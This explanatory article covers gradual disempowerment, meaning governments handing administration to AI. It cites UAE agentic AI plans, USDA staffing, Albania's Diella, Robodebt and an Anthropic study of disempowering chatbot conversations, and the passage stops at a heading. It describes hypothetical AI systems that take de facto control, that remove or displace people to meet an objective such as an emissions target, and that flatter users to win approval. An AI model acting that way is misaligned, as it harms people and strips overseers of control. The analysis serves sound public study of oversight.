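# Gradual handover of government to AI, and the argument that humans are a burden on the environment

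## What is the worry?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace people in them, with no coordinated seizure of power. In government, nobody would plan the handover. Officials would pass one task after another to AI systems because the systems do the work well. Some years later, ministers would still sign the laws but no longer decide much of what is in them. Some people also fear that a system in this position, told to improve something like the environment, might conclude that human beings are the problem and get rid of them.

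People often voice both fears together, though they rest on different evidence. Laid out in full, the worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Governments delegate administration to AI systems in small steps, each of them sensible.
2. The steps add up, until AI systems rule in fact.
3. The ruling system optimises an objective on which people count as a cost.
4. The system acts on that objective and removes people.

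Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. A government could delegate a lot to AI and stay in charge. AI systems could come to rule in fact and look after people fairly well. A system could have an objective that penalises human numbers but never have the means to act on it. Many writers accept that governments will delegate and may lose control by doing so, but reject the idea that the system left in charge would try to remove people.

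### A city and its buses

Suppose a city buys an AI system to set its bus routes. Planners used to redraw the network every few years from surveys. The system redraws it every week from ticket data. Buses run fuller and complaints fall. The council can reject any timetable it dislikes.

Two years later the treasurer asks the same system, which already holds the figures, to draft the transport budget, and then the whole city budget, to which councillors make only minor changes. Later, although nobody in the city has ever voted to be governed by software, the council also lets the system draft the planning rules, which set where people may build homes, shops and roads. The council has a reasonable argument for this, since housing and buses depend on each other.

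Refusing such steps can cause harm. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo began with safety drivers inside marked zones of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good, and used the data from each stage to prepare for the next. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. On those figures, a city that allowed only human drivers would have had more people hurt.

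### The basic terms

Delegation means giving a task or a decision to an AI system while keeping, at least formally, the right to take it back. Abdication means giving up that right, or losing any practical way of using it. Someone who lets an accountant file their tax returns has delegated. If they have also thrown away the records and forgotten how the forms work, they still have the right to sack the accountant, but it is of little use. In the city, the difference depends on whether the council still employs planners who could draw up a bus network themselves. If it does, it can reject the system and carry on. Once those planners have retired without being replaced, rejecting the system may leave the city without buses.

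The constitution determines who has legal authority, but the de facto ruler is whoever decides what actually happens. The two can be separate even without computers. British law still requires the monarch's assent to every act of Parliament, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. A council that approves an AI-drafted budget every spring without reading it is in much the same position. There is no sharp line between ruling and merely approving, but a disagreement gives a fair test. If the councillors want one thing, the system recommends another, and the councillors get their way with consequences the city can bear, then the councillors rule.

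An optimising system chooses the actions that score best on an objective, the quantity it has to raise or lower. People may state the objective outright, or the system may learn it from examples. For a satnav, the objective is travel time. If it sends a stream of lorries past a primary school to save four minutes, the satnav is working correctly, but its objective is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something its designers care about. An action can therefore score well and still have a bad result.

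Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. The word applies to institutions as well as software. A bus company that scraps the late service that hospital cleaners depend on is to that extent badly aligned, whether people or software draw up its timetable.

Finally, disempowerment comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over how their society is run. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The residents of the imaginary city would be relatively disempowered if they enjoyed clean air and punctual buses for decades while losing all say over what the city builds, and many of them might not mind. They would be absolutely disempowered if the planning rules left them unable to find or afford anywhere to live.

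### Where the chain can break

Delegation to AI may stall. Skorburg says that today's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are far more capable than reliable, and thinks this gap protects against an AI takeover for now. The gap does not reassure Skorburg much about the longer run, because most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work around it. Skorburg's main worry is that rebuilding, "not a rebellion".

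*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how delegating to AI systems could leave them in control in practice, even if the systems follow human directions and never scheme. A financial firm's trading systems beat human traders, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and rivals copy these early adopters. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price drops because the systems had the better strategy. Officials do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them successfully. People in this account lose power because overruling the AI systems has become too damaging, not because they are deceived, and the city council would lose power in the same way.

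That may still leave people comfortable. The same profile says that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It also lists the objection that AI systems that are not scheming are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. For the outcome to be worse, something has to make the presence of people lower the score.

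An AI system could drive people out of a city even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Suppose the council tells the system to cut the city's total carbon emissions by 10%. If 400,000 residents emit 5 tonnes each, the total must fall from 2 million tonnes to 1.8 million. The city can reach that target if every resident comes down to 4.5 tonnes, or if 40,000 residents move away and nobody changes anything. A system that drafts the planning rules can bring about those departures by allowing too few new homes. The people who leave go on emitting somewhere else, so their departure does nothing for the climate. If the council had set a target for emissions per resident instead, driving people out would not have helped to meet it, because the average would have stayed at 5 tonnes.

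People can be seen as a burden for reasons unrelated to the environment. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the resources supporting one person might instead run many simulated beings, perhaps millions, who are more sympathetic and morally better than people. Opinion could then shift until keeping a "legacy human" around seems an irresponsible use of resources.

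A system whose score improves when people leave is still far from removing them. Electric buses and insulation may be cheaper ways to meet the emissions target above. Residents can also sue or vote the council out, and as long as either still works, the system does not rule. A system that only sets bus routes can do little worse than run a poor timetable, but one that writes the planning rules can empty a district. The two fears are connected because delegation, though it does not give a system a bad objective, determines how much damage a bad objective can do.

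Each claim depends on the ones before it, so a person can think the first is likely and the last very unlikely. With invented figures, someone might see a 90% chance of extensive delegation to AI, a 60% chance that AI then rules in fact, a 20% chance that a ruling AI has an objective that counts people as a burden, and a 10% chance that such an AI removes them. That person puts the chance of AI rule at 54% and the chance of the whole chain at about 1%. This estimate covers only this route to disaster. In the worst case that 80,000 Hours describes, the most powerful actors stop attending to human needs and humanity may not survive, which could happen without any system choosing it.

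### Where the idea came from

People feared drifting into dependence on machines before there were computers. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate underground rooms while a single worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer, and when it breaks down, the people who depend on it die.

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén moved the story into government in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), a novel he wrote under the name Olof Johannesson. Ministers approve a new computer to reorganise the administration. They fail to see from the wiring diagram what it will do, and discover too late that the government "had abolished itself". A gilded "Government Machine" remains for show, and ministers may sign their names once on every mile of its tape. Citizens keep the vote, but most let an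 automatic device cast it for whichever proposal the computers rank first.

Then the worldwide network fails and most of humanity starves. The survivors blame human incompetence and lust for power, and shut people out of every vital function. The book ends with supercomputers calculating whether to keep human beings. One reason to keep some is tradition, as people kept some horses after the invention of the engine. Another is that humans might be useful as insurance against another collapse. The reason against is the expense. The narrator wonders whether society "can afford mankind", and the question is left unanswered. Triple Canopy reads the narrator as a computer, though SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* leaves open that it may be a human. Alfvén describes nature recovering after the disaster, with clear lakes and clean air, but this plays no part in the supercomputers' reported deliberations.

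Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, bluntly described a gradual handover to machines in his 1995 manifesto. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and he called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning". In the passage, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, until society becomes too complex for humans to run and "turning them off would amount to suicide". People never choose to hand over power, and the machines never seize it. Kaczynski also came close to the second fear when he wrote that the mass of people would be "a useless burden on the system", but he was describing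 a different scenario, in which a human elite keeps control of the machines and may choose to exterminate everyone else.

Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that robot industries, once they had no human competitors, would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec thought taxes on the robots' output might delay this, perhaps for a long time. This would be absolute disempowerment through the market. None of these four writers describes a machine removing people for the sake of nature.

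Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Duvenaud, introduced the current name in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They contrast gradual disempowerment with the scenario that had dominated discussion of AI risk, a sudden takeover in which humans quickly and decisively lose control to AI systems that act against their overseers. They argue that incremental improvement in AI is enough for humans to lose control, because AI that replaces human labour and thinking also weakens people's hold over the institutions that used to need them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that "gradual" only marks a contrast with the standard scenario, and that the process might not take many years.

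For some time, the idea was known mostly to specialists. On October 19, 2026, CBS News brought it to a general American audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

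## What have governments already handed to AI?

By late 2026, governments had given AI systems a lot of advising and drafting work and less decision-making. This is good evidence for the first claim in the chain, that governments delegate in small steps. It is harder to tell how far any one government has gone, because officials use the same phrases for a chatbot that explains a form and for software that could refuse a pension.

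### Five steps of handover

A scale helps to keep the cases apart. Suppose a woman applies to her local authority for a housing grant.

1. AI informs. A chatbot tells her which form to fill in, and officials do everything else.
2. AI drafts. The system writes an assessment of her case. A caseworker corrects it and makes the decision.
3. AI decides with human approval. The system refuses the grant, and the refusal takes effect once a caseworker approves it. Officials call this arrangement a human in the loop.
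4. AI decides subject to appeal. The refusal goes out the same night, and a person looks at it only if she appeals or a supervisor happens to check her file.
5. AI decides and nobody can practicably reverse it. She may still have a right of appeal, but the authority no longer employs anyone who can assess a claim, or she loses her home before the tribunal hears her case.

The largest change comes when a government stops requiring a person to approve each AI decision and only allows appeals, because decisions then stand unless someone acts. In a busy office, the difference can be small. A caseworker who has to review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably accept nearly all of them, so the office works much as if it had only appeals, even though a person formally approves every decision.

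A government can also reach the last step without changing any law, as the imaginary city would once its planners had retired.

### From answering questions to acting

Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form. *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), by the OECD's Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes a recent shift from systems that answer questions and support decisions to systems that take actions.

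The newer kind is commonly called "agentic AI". The OECD defines it as generally consisting of several AI agents that divide up a complex task and may work on it for a long time, within limits that a person sets. The group's members, who write for themselves and not for the OECD, expect real benefits for public services but think the technology is developing faster than its safeguards.

Plenty of government AI remains at the bottom of the scale. The team that runs the Canadian government's website, Canada.ca (2026), spent a year working with 18 departments on AI applications that help people use the site, then published guidance for anyone designing one. The team wants the applications to look and behave alike, partly so that people know they are dealing with an AI. These applications can give wrong answers, but they do not award or refuse anything.

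### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. On April 23, 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. In the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". During that time, the government would assess ministers and agency heads on how well and how quickly they adopted the technology. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce carrying it out.

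The cabinet approved the first services on May 18. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, they fall into four categories, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The government did not name any of the services. Training will cover 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new hires, with separate tracks for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and those who will train the rest. Every ministry also has to form a team, led by its minister, to make the change and measure it.

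Two days later the government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes them in more modest terms than those used in April. One agent supports procurement teams, another helps verify data and review tax files, and a third finds information for customer service staff. The fourth manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults, so it may take some routine actions itself. Otherwise the agents seem to provide information and write drafts, leaving the decisions to officials.

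Much of the next six months was spent on preparation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* reports that organisers of a June workshop asked 50 federal bodies to choose services to redesign and launch within 90 days. On September 9 a ministerial council reviewed the project's first phase, which covered building skills, surveying and assessing the government's tasks, and setting priorities, according to the state news agency's account in Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The ministries had submitted their projects, but the launches were planned for the next phase.

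On November 25 the cabinet approved a full strategy, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for government services in their own words. Mira will open to the public in March 2027, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. Two days later the government named 17 technology partners for FedAI, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. It also enlisted nine companies to help with the training, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

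Some automation was already running. One supplier told The National (2026) that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. Spending one minute checking each decision would take about 4,200 people working eight hours a day. The government could in theory find them, since that is about 5% of the number it is training, but it would lose most of the savings. However, the supplier did not explain what it counts as a decision, and many may be trivial, such as filing a document under the right heading.

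The state oil company, ADNOC, also appears to be ahead of the ministries. Its chief executive told the May retreat that it had more than 115 agents in departments such as finance and auditing, and that its employees had built 3,000 more models for their own daily tasks.

It is unclear what would count as half. In 2025 the federal government ran 1,633 digital services. If it counted only those, it could meet the target with the 817 least used or the 817 most used, with very different results. The wording has also softened. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making, while the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. Roushdy thinks problems of trust and accountability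 still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

### Which tasks may an agent do?

How the UAE sorts its tasks matters more than the percentage. ADGM Academy, the training arm of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, offers a course in which government teams break a service into steps. They mark each step as suitable for automation, for a human with AI help, or for humans only, and add checkpoints that require human review. For a restaurant's licence renewal, for example, a team might automate document collection, let an inspector use AI to review the kitchen's record, and leave the decision to close the restaurant to a person.

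The UAE government publishes its own design guide only in Arabic. The English summary on its portal, *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), limits agents to "authorised" actions and promises human support when people need it. In its cabinet statements of April, May and September, the government did not set out who authorises an action, on what grounds, or which decisions agents may never take. Those rules will determine whether the programme stays in the lower half of the scale, because an agent that decides which families lose their housing support takes more power from officials than one that renews ten million undisputed licences.

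In August the UAE government extended its agentic AI project from services to strategy, foresight and policy. Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official in cabinet affairs, summed up the principle as "Human leads, AI enables" in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* suggested that executive decision-making might well test that principle. AI already has a part in the country's law-making and in strategic planning across 38 federal bodies, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*.

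The most senior use of AI in government so far is in the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 the UAE government said an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. On September 2, 2026, the cabinet approved a more developed version, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialised advisers that analyse proposed laws and policies, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations, while ministers make the decisions. The advisers draw on an approved set of sources, so whoever approves the sources has some influence over what ministers read.

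At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a second system, which will use AI to help issue cabinet decisions quickly and without interruption. The government did not explain whether the system will do more than prepare and circulate the text of decisions ministers have already made. If that is all it does, it counts as drafting, but it would belong near the top of the scale if a decision could take effect because no minister objected in time.

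### Too few people to keep in the loop

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, that keeping a human in the loop to approve AI's work was "untenable" because cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. He said the AI tools would have to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

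Rojas did not name a particular system or claim that the department had already taken people out of its decisions. As a security official, he mostly discussed networks and monitoring tools, not farm payments or food assistance. He said agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". They should run without a person only where an agency has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks, and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The agency would then monitor the agents continuously. Rojas believes his department has such a buffer zone. He also wants more regulation of AI and partly disagrees with what he described as the administration's view that AI companies should have free rein.

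Rojas proposes moving along the scale from approval to something close to appeal, where the agent acts and people find out afterwards. He argues that nobody is left to check the work, which would be just as true if the AI did it badly. Most advocates of delegation argue instead that AI does the work well, as it did with the buses in the imaginary city.

Other American officials at the conference were more cautious or used AI for smaller tasks. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child, since the adult remains responsible. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. A year ago, staff at the National Institutes of Health mostly used AI for personal productivity. They now concentrate on purpose-built applications, and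 the institutes are building a system to apply data and spending rules to all of them. The State Department has a chatbot, StateChat, which one official estimates saves each person about two hours a week.

Australia has written a version of Rojas's idea into official guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technical standards for the Australian government, advises agencies to keep agents under human oversight. One example it gives is a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when necessary. The DTA also requires auditable logs of the system's reasoning. This can work well if somebody has time to read the logs, but an agency that gave up human approval because it had lost staff might struggle to find someone to do so.

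### An AI minister and an AI director

Two governments have given AI systems titles that normally belong to people. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as minister for public procurement. He promised that the government would hand decisions on public tenders to Diella step by step to free them from corruption.

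Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which rules out software. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician answers for whatever it does. When Rama made the announcement, Diella was helping people obtain documents and services on the state's online portal, as it had since January 2025. It was therefore still at the informing step, and its role at the fourth step was only a promise.

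Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The fund holds the state's shares in the national railway and other large companies. SKAI's formal role goes further than that of the UAE's adviser, which only makes recommendations, but with a single vote it cannot outvote the other directors. The legal force of that vote is also uncertain, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, while the fund operates partly under its own law. SKAI's influence, like an adviser's, probably depends on how often the human directors follow its analysis.

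An AI system's title is a poor guide to its power. A tax agency's AI that selects which businesses to audit may affect more people than a virtual minister does, even though it has no title.

### Could a government take the work back?

The cases look less dramatic once the systems in use stand apart from the plans.

| Case | In use | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian website assistants | Inform | |
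| UAE's first four agents | Mostly inform and draft | Agents that act and decide across half of the federal government |
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Approved in September 2026, to inform and draft | A further system to help issue cabinet decisions |
| US Agriculture Department | No system named | Agents that act first and report afterwards |
| Albania's Diella | Informs | Decides public tenders |
| Kazakhstan's SKAI | One vote beside human directors | |

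None of these governments is known to have reached the last step, where nobody can in practice reverse a decision. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did, because they would need to know how often officials overrule the system, how long an office could work without it, and how many employees can still do the job unaided. The UAE's November targets cover other things, including the share of operations that agents support, the number of staff trained, and a 50% cut in the time operations take.

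In October, the country's minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, described an "agents' control tower" to track AI systems' decisions, Sky News Arabia reported. This could provide some of the missing figures if the government publishes them. FedAI's single point of access might also make it fairly easy to cut off a faulty agent, but the government would still need someone to do the agent's work.

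Skorburg's worry about rebuilding human work around AI applies here. If the UAE had withdrawn its procurement agent a month after launch, the buying teams could have returned to the previous month's routine. But the April plan is to redesign policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do, and once a ministry has finished that redesign, it has no earlier routine to return to. Employees who learned the job before the agents came will remember the old routine for some years, but those who join now will only learn to do the job with agents.

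Alongside the April plan, the cabinet made digital records the official source of core data, which federal bodies will collect once and then share. If a clerk enters a wrong date of birth, every agent that relies on the record may repeat the mistake, though a single correction could also fix it everywhere.

OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, treats the UAE plan as a possible future risk and records no harm so far. Harm would most likely appear first in individual cases. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) considers what such agents could do in India, where digital systems already play a large part in welfare and misidentifying someone can have serious consequences. An agent that automatically cancelled benefits or denied pensions could magnify those errors, so the magazine recommends that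 agents gather the evidence and people make the consequential decisions. A pensioner who wins an appeal after six months may recover all the money but will have had to live without it in the meantime.

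## Why would people hand over more than they intended?

An official who passes one more task to an AI system usually has a good reason. The system costs less or works faster, a rival already has one, or the office has more work than its staff can do.

Sometimes the system also gives better answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 questions about the rules for food stamps and other benefits, and tested staff at Los Angeles charities who help people claim them. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Others saw suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%, so even the worst chatbot did slightly better than unaided caseworkers. A separate evaluation in the same city, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, found that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest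 cases. A manager who refused such a tool would leave some families without money the law entitles them to.

Budget cuts make the handover hard to reverse. Once a finance ministry cuts an agency's budget by the wages it expects AI to save, the agency cannot go back to human caseworkers without asking for the money again.

Rivalry adds to the pressure to hand over decisions. Suppose customs officers at one port approve the release of every container, which takes a day. A neighbouring port lets an AI system release containers within an hour and inspects some of them afterwards, so shipping companies start to move their business there. Both ports might prefer that everyone kept human approval, but a port that kept it alone would lose business. Armies face a similar choice, with more at stake, if they expect an enemy to decide in seconds. Agencies within one government also compete for money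 and ministers' approval, and the UAE's leaders already assess their agencies partly on how fast they adopt AI.

### The public has AI too

Demand for government services may also grow, because AI makes them easier to request. Someone who would once have given up on a benefits appeal can now have a chatbot write it in a minute.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for existing cases of "flooding", meaning a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that substantially strains a service. They searched the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries, from benefits and courts to public consultations. AI models suggested services and gathered sources, and a person checked every case. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official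 or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified.

Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases showed both changes. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In 87% of all the cases, AI wrote the text and people submitted it by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites by themselves.

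The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of these services were getting busier before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But officials can attribute a surge to AI only if they notice its use, and a short online form looks much the same whether a person or AI filled it in. Schmitz thinks the true number of affected services is probably higher, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

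Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods of submissions. Fees, identity checks and limits on the number of claims per person worked in earlier surges, and officials can introduce them quickly. In one Japanese consultation, the authorities blocked submissions by internet address. But fees put off poor people first, and many places forbid charging for a welfare application. Hiring more staff costs money, and redesigning a service can take years.

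Flooding therefore makes AI look better than the alternatives, but it does not force a government to automate. Governments responded by introducing AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and by adding barriers such as fees in 14. Nearly all the tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates, so people still made the decisions.

### Two minutes a case, then 23 seconds

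An agency can keep its rule that a person must approve every decision and still lose most of the rule's benefit as the number of decisions grows. In a hypothetical office, 20 reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year, or 32,000 hours in total. If the office's AI system proposes a million decisions a year, the reviewers have 115 seconds for each one, but that falls to 23 seconds if the number rises to five million and the office hires no more reviewers.

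If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewers could do 192,000 a year. That covers almost one in five cases when there are a million a year, but fewer than one in 25 when there are five million. They approve the rest more or less on trust.

Hurrying gives people less time for this work and also makes them worse at it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too heavily on software that advises them. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who rely on mental shortcuts more easily treat the outcome as the machine's responsibility, and those who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly. A reviewer with 23 seconds might reasonably feel that nobody could blame them for missing something.

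### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice from one. Several experiments suggest that automation bias is not overwhelming. If it were, human approval would be worthless even when people had plenty of time to decide.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets did not seem any more willing to take correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

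Dutch police officers were also selective about following recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. In *'Just like I thought'*, they trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional judgment, and explaining the recommendation made no difference to their trust. Under human oversight, an officer with sound instincts may therefore stop a bad recommendation, but one with a prejudice may follow recommendations that match it and ignore those that would have corrected it.

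Disagreeing with an algorithm doesn't necessarily show good judgment either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which people who departed from an algorithm's advice typically did so at the wrong times. American judges often overrule algorithmic advice, usually for the worse. The review also found that people, including experts, tend to check less for themselves once they have an automated recommendation. The newer experiments only partly contradict this finding.

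The experiments make it hard to argue that officials naturally obey machines. They are less reassuring about an office where the workload has grown fivefold and the system is wrong once in 200 cases, because the participants had not spent three years approving recommendations that were nearly always right, with a backlog waiting.

### What stopped Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a bad automated system can stay in use even when many people know something is wrong. It began in 2015 and used a simple calculation, not modern AI. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Previously, staff investigated mismatches between a person's tax records and benefit claims before demanding money. Under the new scheme, software divided the person's yearly income from tax office records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared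 the result with what they had reported each fortnight.

The software could wrongly flag anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would record A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for every fortnight she was on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed.

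Automation also increased the volume of work, from about 20,000 such cases a year handled by staff to about 20,000 letters a week at the scheme's height. The government had already included more than A$1 billion of expected savings in its budget, which gave it a strong reason not to examine the scheme too closely.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging might be unlawful, and tribunal members later ruled against many of the debts. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal them, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the letters kept going out to other people.

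A court case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, took up the case of Deanna Amato, a council worker whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019, days after announcing that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, the government conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was not valid. The next year it agreed to repay A$721 million, and in 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme.

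*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists several challenges to government algorithms that succeeded with full access to the evidence, including Robodebt, benefits cases in Idaho and Arkansas, and the challenge to a Dutch childcare benefits system that brought down the government in 2021. A challenge to automated welfare in Indiana failed without any access, but people in California overturned mass lockouts from unemployment payments without access.

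In Australia, an independent court and lawyers willing to bring a case succeeded where the department's own checks had failed. The fault was also easy to explain. A judge can follow the averaging calculation in a few minutes, but might need months of expert evidence to understand why a modern AI system refused someone a pension.

### Which skills matter

After the concession, officials could go back to asking people for payslips and bank statements. But an office that relies on AI may lose the staff who can do such work, even if it keeps its best experts for the difficult cases. AI usually takes over the easy cases first, and new caseworkers learn on those.

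Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on their values. In their example, sailors who use satellite navigation have mostly forgotten how to steer by the stars, but few have lost control of their lives as a result. By the same test, staff in a benefits office can safely forget long division, but they still need to be able to recognise an unfair refusal.

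### When people like the advice

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic (which makes the AI model Claude) and two other institutions, studied how often AI might weaken people's judgment in everyday use. They used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading private conversations themselves.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation with an AI could distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It could replace their moral judgment, as when someone repeatedly asks the AI whether their partner is a bad person. Or it could lead them to act against their own values. The researchers' example of this third risk is close to government. Someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write a comment on a development plan, then sends it even though it does not express their real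 position.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software.

These figures measure risk, not harm. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

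The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not establish why it rose. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, and users who leave ratings are not typical.

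Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. But when they had acted against their own values or judgment, they rated the conversations well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done.

A company that trained its AI only to win approval might therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, software used in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. This suggests that ordinary training does not strongly encourage such answers, but does not correct the problem either.

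The study covers private users of one company's product, so it cannot establish how ministers treat their advisers. But it suggests that a ministry should be wary of judging an AI adviser by how much officials like it. The Dutch police officers preferred advice that agreed with them, and a minister might too.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest how individual habits could spread to institutions. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, while their work reflects what their members value less and less, more of the economy's important work will also come to reflect people's values less.

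### An adviser that benefits from being trusted

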